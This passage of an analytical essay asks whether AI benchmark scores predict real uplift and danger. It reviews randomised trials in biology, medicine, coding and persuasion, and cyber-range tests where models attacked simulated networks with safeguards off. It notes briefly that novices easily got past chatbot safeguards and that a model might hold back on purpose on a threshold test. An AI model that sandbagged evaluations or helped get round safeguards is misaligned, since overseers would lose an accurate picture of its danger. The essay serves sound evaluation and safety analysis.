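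These success rates are much lower than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR time horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index scores and compared them with horizons from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, with the models matched, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those frontier ratios imply that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

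Matching the models reduces the larger OpenAI ratio from 133 to 33, so a factor of four comes from comparing different models. Differences between the tasks could explain much of the rest. Naam argues that benchmark builders need tasks that a program can mark, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ones. In a company, an agent may have to guess what a colleague wants or discover that the request rests on a mistake.

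Some requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Benchmark builders try to remove impossible tasks, but researchers can't always know in advance which of their ideas will work. If one task in ten at OpenAI were impossible, the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would be about half an hour instead of 12 minutes, based on a logistic curve through the figures above.

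The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to the project, whereas a company's estimate presumably refers to a colleague who already knows the code. If that colleague takes a third as long, the task counts as a third as long and the agent's horizon shrinks by the same factor. Together with the impossible tasks, this would explain a factor of seven or eight out of 33.

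Definitions of success also differ. A benchmark task usually counts as a success if the final result passes, while OpenAI's figure covers only work that agents finished unaided. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026. This doesn't show that Claude in May was better than OpenAI's agents in October, because each company chose its own tasks and definition of success.

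A constant ratio of 33 would have little effect on comparisons between models, but Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which is more serious. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

The success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster progress. On a curve with the slope that METR originally found, a rise from 23% to 46% means that the 50% horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months. It therefore doubled about every four months, close to METR's trend. Both results could be right if agents improved faster on long tasks than at eliminating their last failures on short ones, because those failures would hold down the 80% horizon.

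The mix of tasks may also have changed. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. It also announces that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the October figures, because an agent may complete some long tasks with guidance and still finish fewer than half of much shorter ones alone.

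### Does better AI speed up research as a whole?

For a company trying to produce better models, completing tasks is only an intermediate result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the increase still implies that a researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In one standard economic formula, where code and all other work matter equally, eight times the code would multiply output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

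Anthropic's own estimate was lower. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had made a different comparison, between research with AI and research without it.

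METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Possible reasons include that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

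The assessment is weaker evidence about useful work than it may seem, because its main outcome is another set of benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

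### Twenty-eight deployments

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* describes 28 cases in which, it argues, good scores did not lead to good results. In one, a sepsis alarm from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. In another, coding assistants put security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions. The cases also include students who completed more work with AI's help but did not necessarily learn more.

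The paper's main text gives no search method or rule for including a case, and in one place it gives the total as 25 cases instead of 28. The paper is about generative AI, but several of the systems are not generative, including Epic's alarm and COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts have used in sentencing.

A collection of failures can't show how often high-scoring systems fail. Twenty-eight failures would be alarming among 40 deployments but not among 10,000. It also can't show whether lower-scoring systems would have done worse, which someone choosing between A and B needs to know.

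The cases are better evidence of how a score can mislead. Some tests measured a convenient substitute for what people needed. For example, a healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Other tests reported an average that hid poor results for particular groups. A higher score does not necessarily fix either problem. If a coding benchmark checks only whether programs work, a model's score could rise from 95% to 98% while it writes just as many programs with security flaws.

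## Randomised trials of what people achieve with AI

Unlike a collection of failed deployments, randomised trials show how people perform with AI compared with how they perform without it. Researchers assign people at random to one of these two conditions, give both groups the same tasks, and call the difference in their results the uplift.

Without a control group, researchers would credit the AI with successes that people could have managed with a search engine. In one laboratory trial, 55% of novices who had only the internet completed a task that the organisers had expected to be much harder. Random assignment helps prevent another error, because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't.

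A trial that compares people working with and without an AI system shows whether the system helps, but not whether model B helps more than model A. Testing that requires assigning some people to A and others to B. Few trials do this, partly because of the cost. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI, 40% with A and 43% with B. A trial with about 80 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of A over no AI. An equal chance of detecting B's advantage over A would require about 4,200 people per group. Comparing A's uplift in one trial with B's in another doesn't solve the problem, because the trials also differ in their participants and tasks.

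### Biology on a computer and in the laboratory

Three studies have tested whether AI helps novices with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered questions and did programming tasks on a computer. In the other two studies, they worked in a laboratory with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial run for the research organisation Active Site. All three studies compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone, so none tested a stronger model against a weaker one.

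| | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| People | 57 | 10 | 153 |
| Models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | o1 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Success without AI | About 5% of answers | 1 of 5 people | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) |
| Success with AI | Over 17% of answers | 3 of 5 people | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) |
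| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | No interval given | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Assignment to AI or no AI was only partly random. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions over two months, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. The other 47 could program and typically did one long task each.

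The novices often did worse than the models they used. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25% with AI, while a model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills, the figures were 42% and 61%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result is doubtful because a few participants found questions from the exam online, and the team stopped collecting data on that exam early.

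Still, the gain over internet search was large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22%. Safeguards seem to have done little to stop the novices, since 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting round them.

At Los Alamos, three of the five people with AI completed the whole procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in favour of AI would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the control group, but its description of the retries implies two. Staff helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that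 researchers running uplift studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues had 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, work alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together stand in for the stages of making a virus. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which only nine people did, four with AI and five without. The team had planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it.

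With so few successes, the main result is compatible with AI having greatly helped or greatly hindered participants. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, leading at 21 of 22 recorded steps. These results fit a modest benefit that was rarely enough for people to finish.

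An effect as large as the one on the computer tasks looks unlikely. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise that to about 23%. That is 3.4 times as many, which is above the upper limit of 2.62 in the interval for the main result.

The two trials used largely the same models, so weaker models can't explain this difference. Hong and colleagues chose theirs partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading reasoning model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But the tasks were different. The computer tasks were benchmark questions that people answered with a model's help, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to judge by eye whether something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video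 can show a technique.

Novices also have trouble recognising a bad answer. Experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, and an expert who gets a flawed reply can spot the flaw or ask a better question. On one laboratory task, the models often gave incorrect details, and people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it. Some novices used the models poorly (two in five never uploaded an image), but heavier users were not clearly more successful.

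### Medical decisions

Similar losses occur when members of the public ask chatbots about their health. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues studied this in a trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or was in a control group that could use any source.

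Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using them did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases. The three-point difference between A and B is small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between models and users in naming a condition. The trial assigned people to different models, so it could also have shown that a stronger model helps more, but users of all three models did no better than the control group.

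In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a citation that supported it, the share of correct advice that physicians adopted after a wrong first answer rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92% to 35%.

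Based on these figures, replacing a 95% accurate model with a 98% accurate one would raise physicians' accuracy by roughly two percentage points if the advice came with supporting citations, and by roughly half a point if it didn't. This estimate assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the physician's, and that physicians never abandon a right answer that the model confirms. Physicians who readily accept advice gain more from a better model, but are also more exposed to the errors it still makes.

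### Experienced developers

The best-known trial in software tested AI that is already out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and a virtual coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one. When allowed AI, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor.

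Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20%, so surveys in which people report how much faster a new model has made them may be unreliable.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks. The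 cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged developers from taking part.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI. METR calls its estimate a bad proxy for the real effect and is redesigning the study.

Giving everyone AI and varying only the model would ease the recruitment problem and answer the question about A and B. But a developer who is used to B might dislike going back to A almost as much as working without AI, and detecting a small difference between models would require far more tasks.

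### Persuasion

AI has a clear advantage in written persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. AI shifted people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1), even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After the debaters were coached with transcripts and practice against the AI, its advantage was still 4.1 points.

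In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence over a neutral chat, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

To test why AI was more persuasive, the team also slowed the models to the debaters' speed and cut their messages to a similar length. The advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A model's score on a test of factual accuracy might therefore be a poor predictor of how persuasive it is.

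Among the people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These experiments compare AI with people, and the main estimates pool several models. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best, which suggests that the choice of model matters. But this result doesn't show how much more persuasive a model would be if it scored a few points higher on benchmarks.

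### Experiments that vary the model

A few experiments give different people different models. The most direct is *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). It turned 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into conversations, and randomly gave people either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b to help answer them. It also tested both models alone on the same questions, so the gap between the models' scores can be compared with the gap between their users' scores.

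Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments with 13 models each, reported in two papers with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The first (Merali, 2024) studied 300 professional translators, and the second (Merali, 2025) studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Both measure capability by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of by benchmark scores.

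*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) compared people using assistants built on models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 base models of very different sizes in experiments with almost 77,000 people in total.

| Experiment | Difference between models | Difference in people's results |
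|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 25 points when working alone | 9 points, or 5 if people first tried the question themselves |
| Merali, translators | Ten times the compute | 12.3% faster; grades 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Merali, other professionals | Ten times the compute | About 6% less time, but not distinguishable from zero; no change in quality |
| *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* | 3 to 8 billion parameters | Clearly better |
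| | 8 to 70 billion parameters | No reliable difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, all models | Ten times the compute | 1.59 points more persuasion (1.07 to 2.13) |
| The same, models tuned by their developers | Ten times the compute | 0.32 points more (−1.18 to 1.85) |

Better models usually helped people more, but users' results differed considerably less than the models' own scores. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, for each point of difference between the models, users' scores differed by 0.36 points if they went straight to the chatbot and by 0.2 points if they tried the question first. If the same ratios held near the maximum score, B's three-point lead would raise users' scores by about one point or less. The gap narrowed because users left out information that the strong model would have needed and caught some of the weak model's mistakes.

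Merali found a more extreme version of this. Expert graders marked the work from 0 to 7, and on analytical tasks the models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute. The best model averaged over 6. People who used the models averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used, because they improved the weakest models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. These results suggest that a company would get better reports by sending out the model's draft unedited, in which case the model's unaided score would matter much more. However, the tasks were short, and a real client might catch problems the graders missed.

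In the same experiment, tasks did take less time with newer models, by 8% for each year of model progress. The four leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September were about five weeks of progress apart, which at that rate would save about 12 seconds on a 25-minute task. This may be an overestimate, because Merali assigns workers without AI a model date of November 2022, so the slope may include some of the difference between having AI and not having it. That difference is far larger (access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81%) and is a poor guide to how much the next model will add.

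How developers train a model after pretraining seems to affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, which they treated as equal in scale, and found the newer one 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. An earlier study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), found that the leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

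In programming, *The RealHumanEval* (2024) reports on 243 people who coded with one of several models, from CodeLlama-7b to GPT-4o. The differences in their productivity were not proportional to the differences in the models' benchmark scores.

None of these experiments compares two models near a benchmark's ceiling. Most compare models separated by years or by a tenfold difference in compute, and a straight line fitted over such a range could hide a sudden jump. For example, a model reliable enough that people stop checking its work might save far more time than the line predicts. Most of the experiments also used ordinary chat windows. Merali found smaller and less certain gains on tasks that required other software, but the models in that experiment couldn't operate the software themselves, whereas current agents can.

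### Why better trials are hard to run

A laboratory trial comparing A with B would need about 9,500 people in each group to distinguish a completion rate of 6% from one of 7%. Each person could also need a lot of laboratory time; Active Site gave its novices up to 156 hours each. Recording how far people get, or how long they take, gives more information per participant than counting the few who finish. Hong and colleagues found their clearest signs of a benefit with these measures. But people can get further and still fail, and the danger of a task depends on whether they succeed.

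New models also come out faster than trials can finish. Participants in the Active Site study gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Adding new models partway through was realistic, but it made it harder to tell which models the result describes. The paper appeared six months after the last session. An old trial can still show how people go wrong with AI, which may change more slowly than the models do. But it can't put an upper limit on the uplift from current models.

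People are also learning to use AI better. Active Site gave its participants four hours of general training in using AI, and most novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did worse than the models did alone. With a year's practice, or an interface that prompts the model well for them, the same people might get much more from the same model. If users' skill stops limiting the results, differences between models will matter more than they did in these trials.

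Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes and leave out parts of the problem. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, so success in their trial would not have shown that someone could complete the whole project alone. On the other hand, their volunteers were paid by the hour and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could work for years.

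Averages are also the wrong statistic for some harms, because a single success by an unusually able or persistent person may be enough to cause them. Even if none of 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could have been as high as 3.8%, or about one in 26.

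## Tests and incidents that bear on danger

Hacking tests can resemble the real harm more closely than the biology trials did. A model can attempt a whole attack on a simulated company network that runs much the same software as a real one, and nobody is harmed if it succeeds. Testers have also built hacking tests at many levels of difficulty, so we can check whether two models with nearly the same score on an easy test also scored similarly on a hard one.

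### How the standard hacking tests ran out

Many of these tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 of them, all from professional competitions. According to AI World, Anthropic's models rose from a score of about 17% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to scores in the 60s, 70s and then 90s. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly every challenge, and Anthropic wrote in its report on that model that Cybench was no longer useful for tracking progress. Claude Mythos Preview then solved all 35 challenges in Anthropic's version of the test on each of ten attempts.

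David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the firm's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

The highest achievable score on some hacking tests is also well below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates this maximum for several tests. ExploitGym asks models to take full control of a program through one of 898 known flaws, but its makers think only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI ran the test the same way, that is about two thirds of the estimated maximum.

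Some of the tests are also small. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, has only 41 tasks, so B's three-point lead over A would amount to about one task.

### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One of its older ranges, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network where AISI deliberately left a way in. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

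AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The builders did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the run counts, times and costs.

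| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI tested them with their safeguards disabled. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software had no patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The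 network was smaller than most real ones, with no cloud services or real users. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this left the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

Luck can't explain the difference between the models. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, its true rate could be no higher than about 22%. But Zero Energy is a single test item, and repeated attempts at it show much less about how the models would do on other networks.

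They also don't show how big the improvement was. If the attack needed 32 steps in a row, as The Last Ones does, and each step were equally likely to fail, a model could go from 22% to 78% by raising its accuracy on each step from 95.4% to 99.2%. That is about the size of the gap between A and B. The jump from never to always could come from a modest gain in reliability. But AISI's description suggests that reliability was not all that improved. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range.

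Zero Energy took five months to build, and scores reached the ceiling the first time AISI used it. The success rate can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but the newer model was 2.8 times as fast and 2.6 times as cheap. Time and cost can still distinguish models after success rates reach the ceiling, and they matter to an attacker with a limited budget.

### What the older tests had shown

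The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 both nearly completed The Last Ones, the older range. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on Zero Energy. Its high score on a network with a planted route did not mean that it could find a route of its own, at least with the time and prompting that AISI gave it.

The best comparison for GPT-6 Astra comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers. The report gives results for both models on easy and hard tests.

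| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: whole attacks in many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: current real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The weaker model already solved 94% of the network tasks, so the stronger model gained only six points by solving all of them. On real software, the stronger model solved two and a half times as many challenges, a gap nobody could have worked out from the network scores. On the long scenarios, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.9. The same factor would raise a score of 94% to 98.4%. The observed 100% is consistent with an improvement of that size, but also with a far greater one.

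The near-ceiling tests ranked the models correctly but could not show that the improvement was uneven. Evasion scores were far below the ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor. This matters for interpreting Zero Energy, where a model had no need to hide from anyone.

Irregular's difficulty labels poorly predicted which FrontierCyber challenges GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. It solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

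A newer model doesn't always bring a jump like this. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year and found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe of the flaws the newer model discovered. Each success cost about the same or slightly more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the newer model had not reached a new threshold. Cases in which a small gap concealed a big one get more attention than cases like this, so they may not be typical.

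### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview (2026) describes "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Both models were at the ceiling on Cybench, so it did not show the leap. CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger 1,507 past software flaws, showed some of it. Mythos Preview scored 83%, and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, later revised to 74%.

The clearest difference came from a test based on flaws in a real web browser, Firefox 147. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 15.2%, according to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report. The two models tied on Cybench, a less realistic test, but here Mythos Preview's odds of success were 29 times as high. Mythos Preview used four different flaws and Opus 4.6 relied on one, so the percentages measure repeated success with a few flaws, not a general success rate across browsers.

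Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The suite has 95 tasks in four levels, so if the levels are equally large, the gap is less than one task. On The Last Ones, however, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two runs out of ten, and Mythos Preview had succeeded in three. Sceptics cited these results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated.

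AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs this time. Two equally able models would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time, so the gap on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that Mythos Preview is more able, and the Cooling Tower result is better evidence.

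Epoch AI attributes the confusion to two causes. Some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many used nearly saturated tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including new ones that were not yet saturated, into one index. On this index, the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but the index shows a gap that the older tests did not show.

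This gap is harder to see in results outside the tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so they could repair their software, and Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the programme, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a very widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the developers had used before.

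Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but perhaps only somewhat better at finding them. An attacker has to do both, so a large lead on a test of exploitation will matter most where flaws are already known or easy to find.

### What a cut near the top is worth

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%.

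The removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor in percentage points, and 27% of it on the logistic scale, where points near the ceiling count for more. It also doubled the model's error rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If each score were the chance of completing one step of an attack, and mistakes could not be corrected, a ten-step attack would succeed 37% of the time before the removal, 12% after it, and almost never with the predecessor.

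The cut can also be expressed as time. Kimi K3 came out about three months before Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the model improved steadily over those months, 27% of the gain is three or four weeks of progress. A delay of that length would be of some use to defenders racing to repair their systems, but it would not stop the progress.

The cut may matter less than this for two reasons. An attacker who can easily retry a step would hardly notice the difference between 81% and 90.5%. And Moonshot published the model's weights, so anyone with the skill and computing power could train it further on the missing material. On the other hand, if the removal left the model unable to do one kind of task that real attacks depend on, it would be safer than a nine-point cut suggests. The average score doesn't show whether that happened or the model just became slightly worse at everything.

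### How safety frameworks use test scores

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which require stronger precautions for more dangerous capabilities. A framework defines a threshold, such as being able to attack well-defended systems unaided. The developer then tests a model on tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do. If the model fails, the developer can argue that it is below the threshold.

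Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is above the threshold, and that models above it pass such a test 95% of the time while models below it pass 30% of the time. Failing the test lowers the chance that the new model is above the threshold to about 2%, but passing raises it only to 44%, because many models below the threshold also pass. As models get better at test questions in general, more of those below the threshold will pass, and once 95% of them do, the result will no longer change the estimate.

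This argument depends on the low score, so the test has to be good enough to make that score reliable. A dangerous model could fail if the tasks are broken, the budget is too small or the prompts are poor. It might also refuse, or hold back on purpose. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompts.

A score at a test's ceiling cannot rule out dangerous capability, but it does not prove that a model is above the danger threshold either, since the test may be much easier than a real attack. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have faced this problem. Anthropic stopped relying on Cybench and moved to CyberGym and Firefox 147. Its later report on Claude Mythos 5.1 includes ExploitBench, ExploitGym and OSS-Fuzz, another test based on real software. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on those three tests and Firefox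 147. The comparison does not list CyberGym.

OpenAI had a similar experience with ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for the company's previous model. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the test with flaws from the preceding three months, and the same model scored 39.0%. The lower score leaves room for stronger models to score higher. It also suggests that the 100% overstated what GPT-6 Astra could do with unfamiliar flaws, either because the old ones were easier or because the model had learned about them in training.

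OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical. GPT-6 Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical, and OpenAI later concluded that the model had reached it.

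AISI says the Zero Energy results support this rating. The results fit the second route well but are weaker evidence for the first. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device, but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The unsolved Elite challenges are among the few tests that can still help rule out a capability, but a model that failed all of, say, 20 challenges could still have a true success rate of up to 14%.

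### Access, safeguards and conduct

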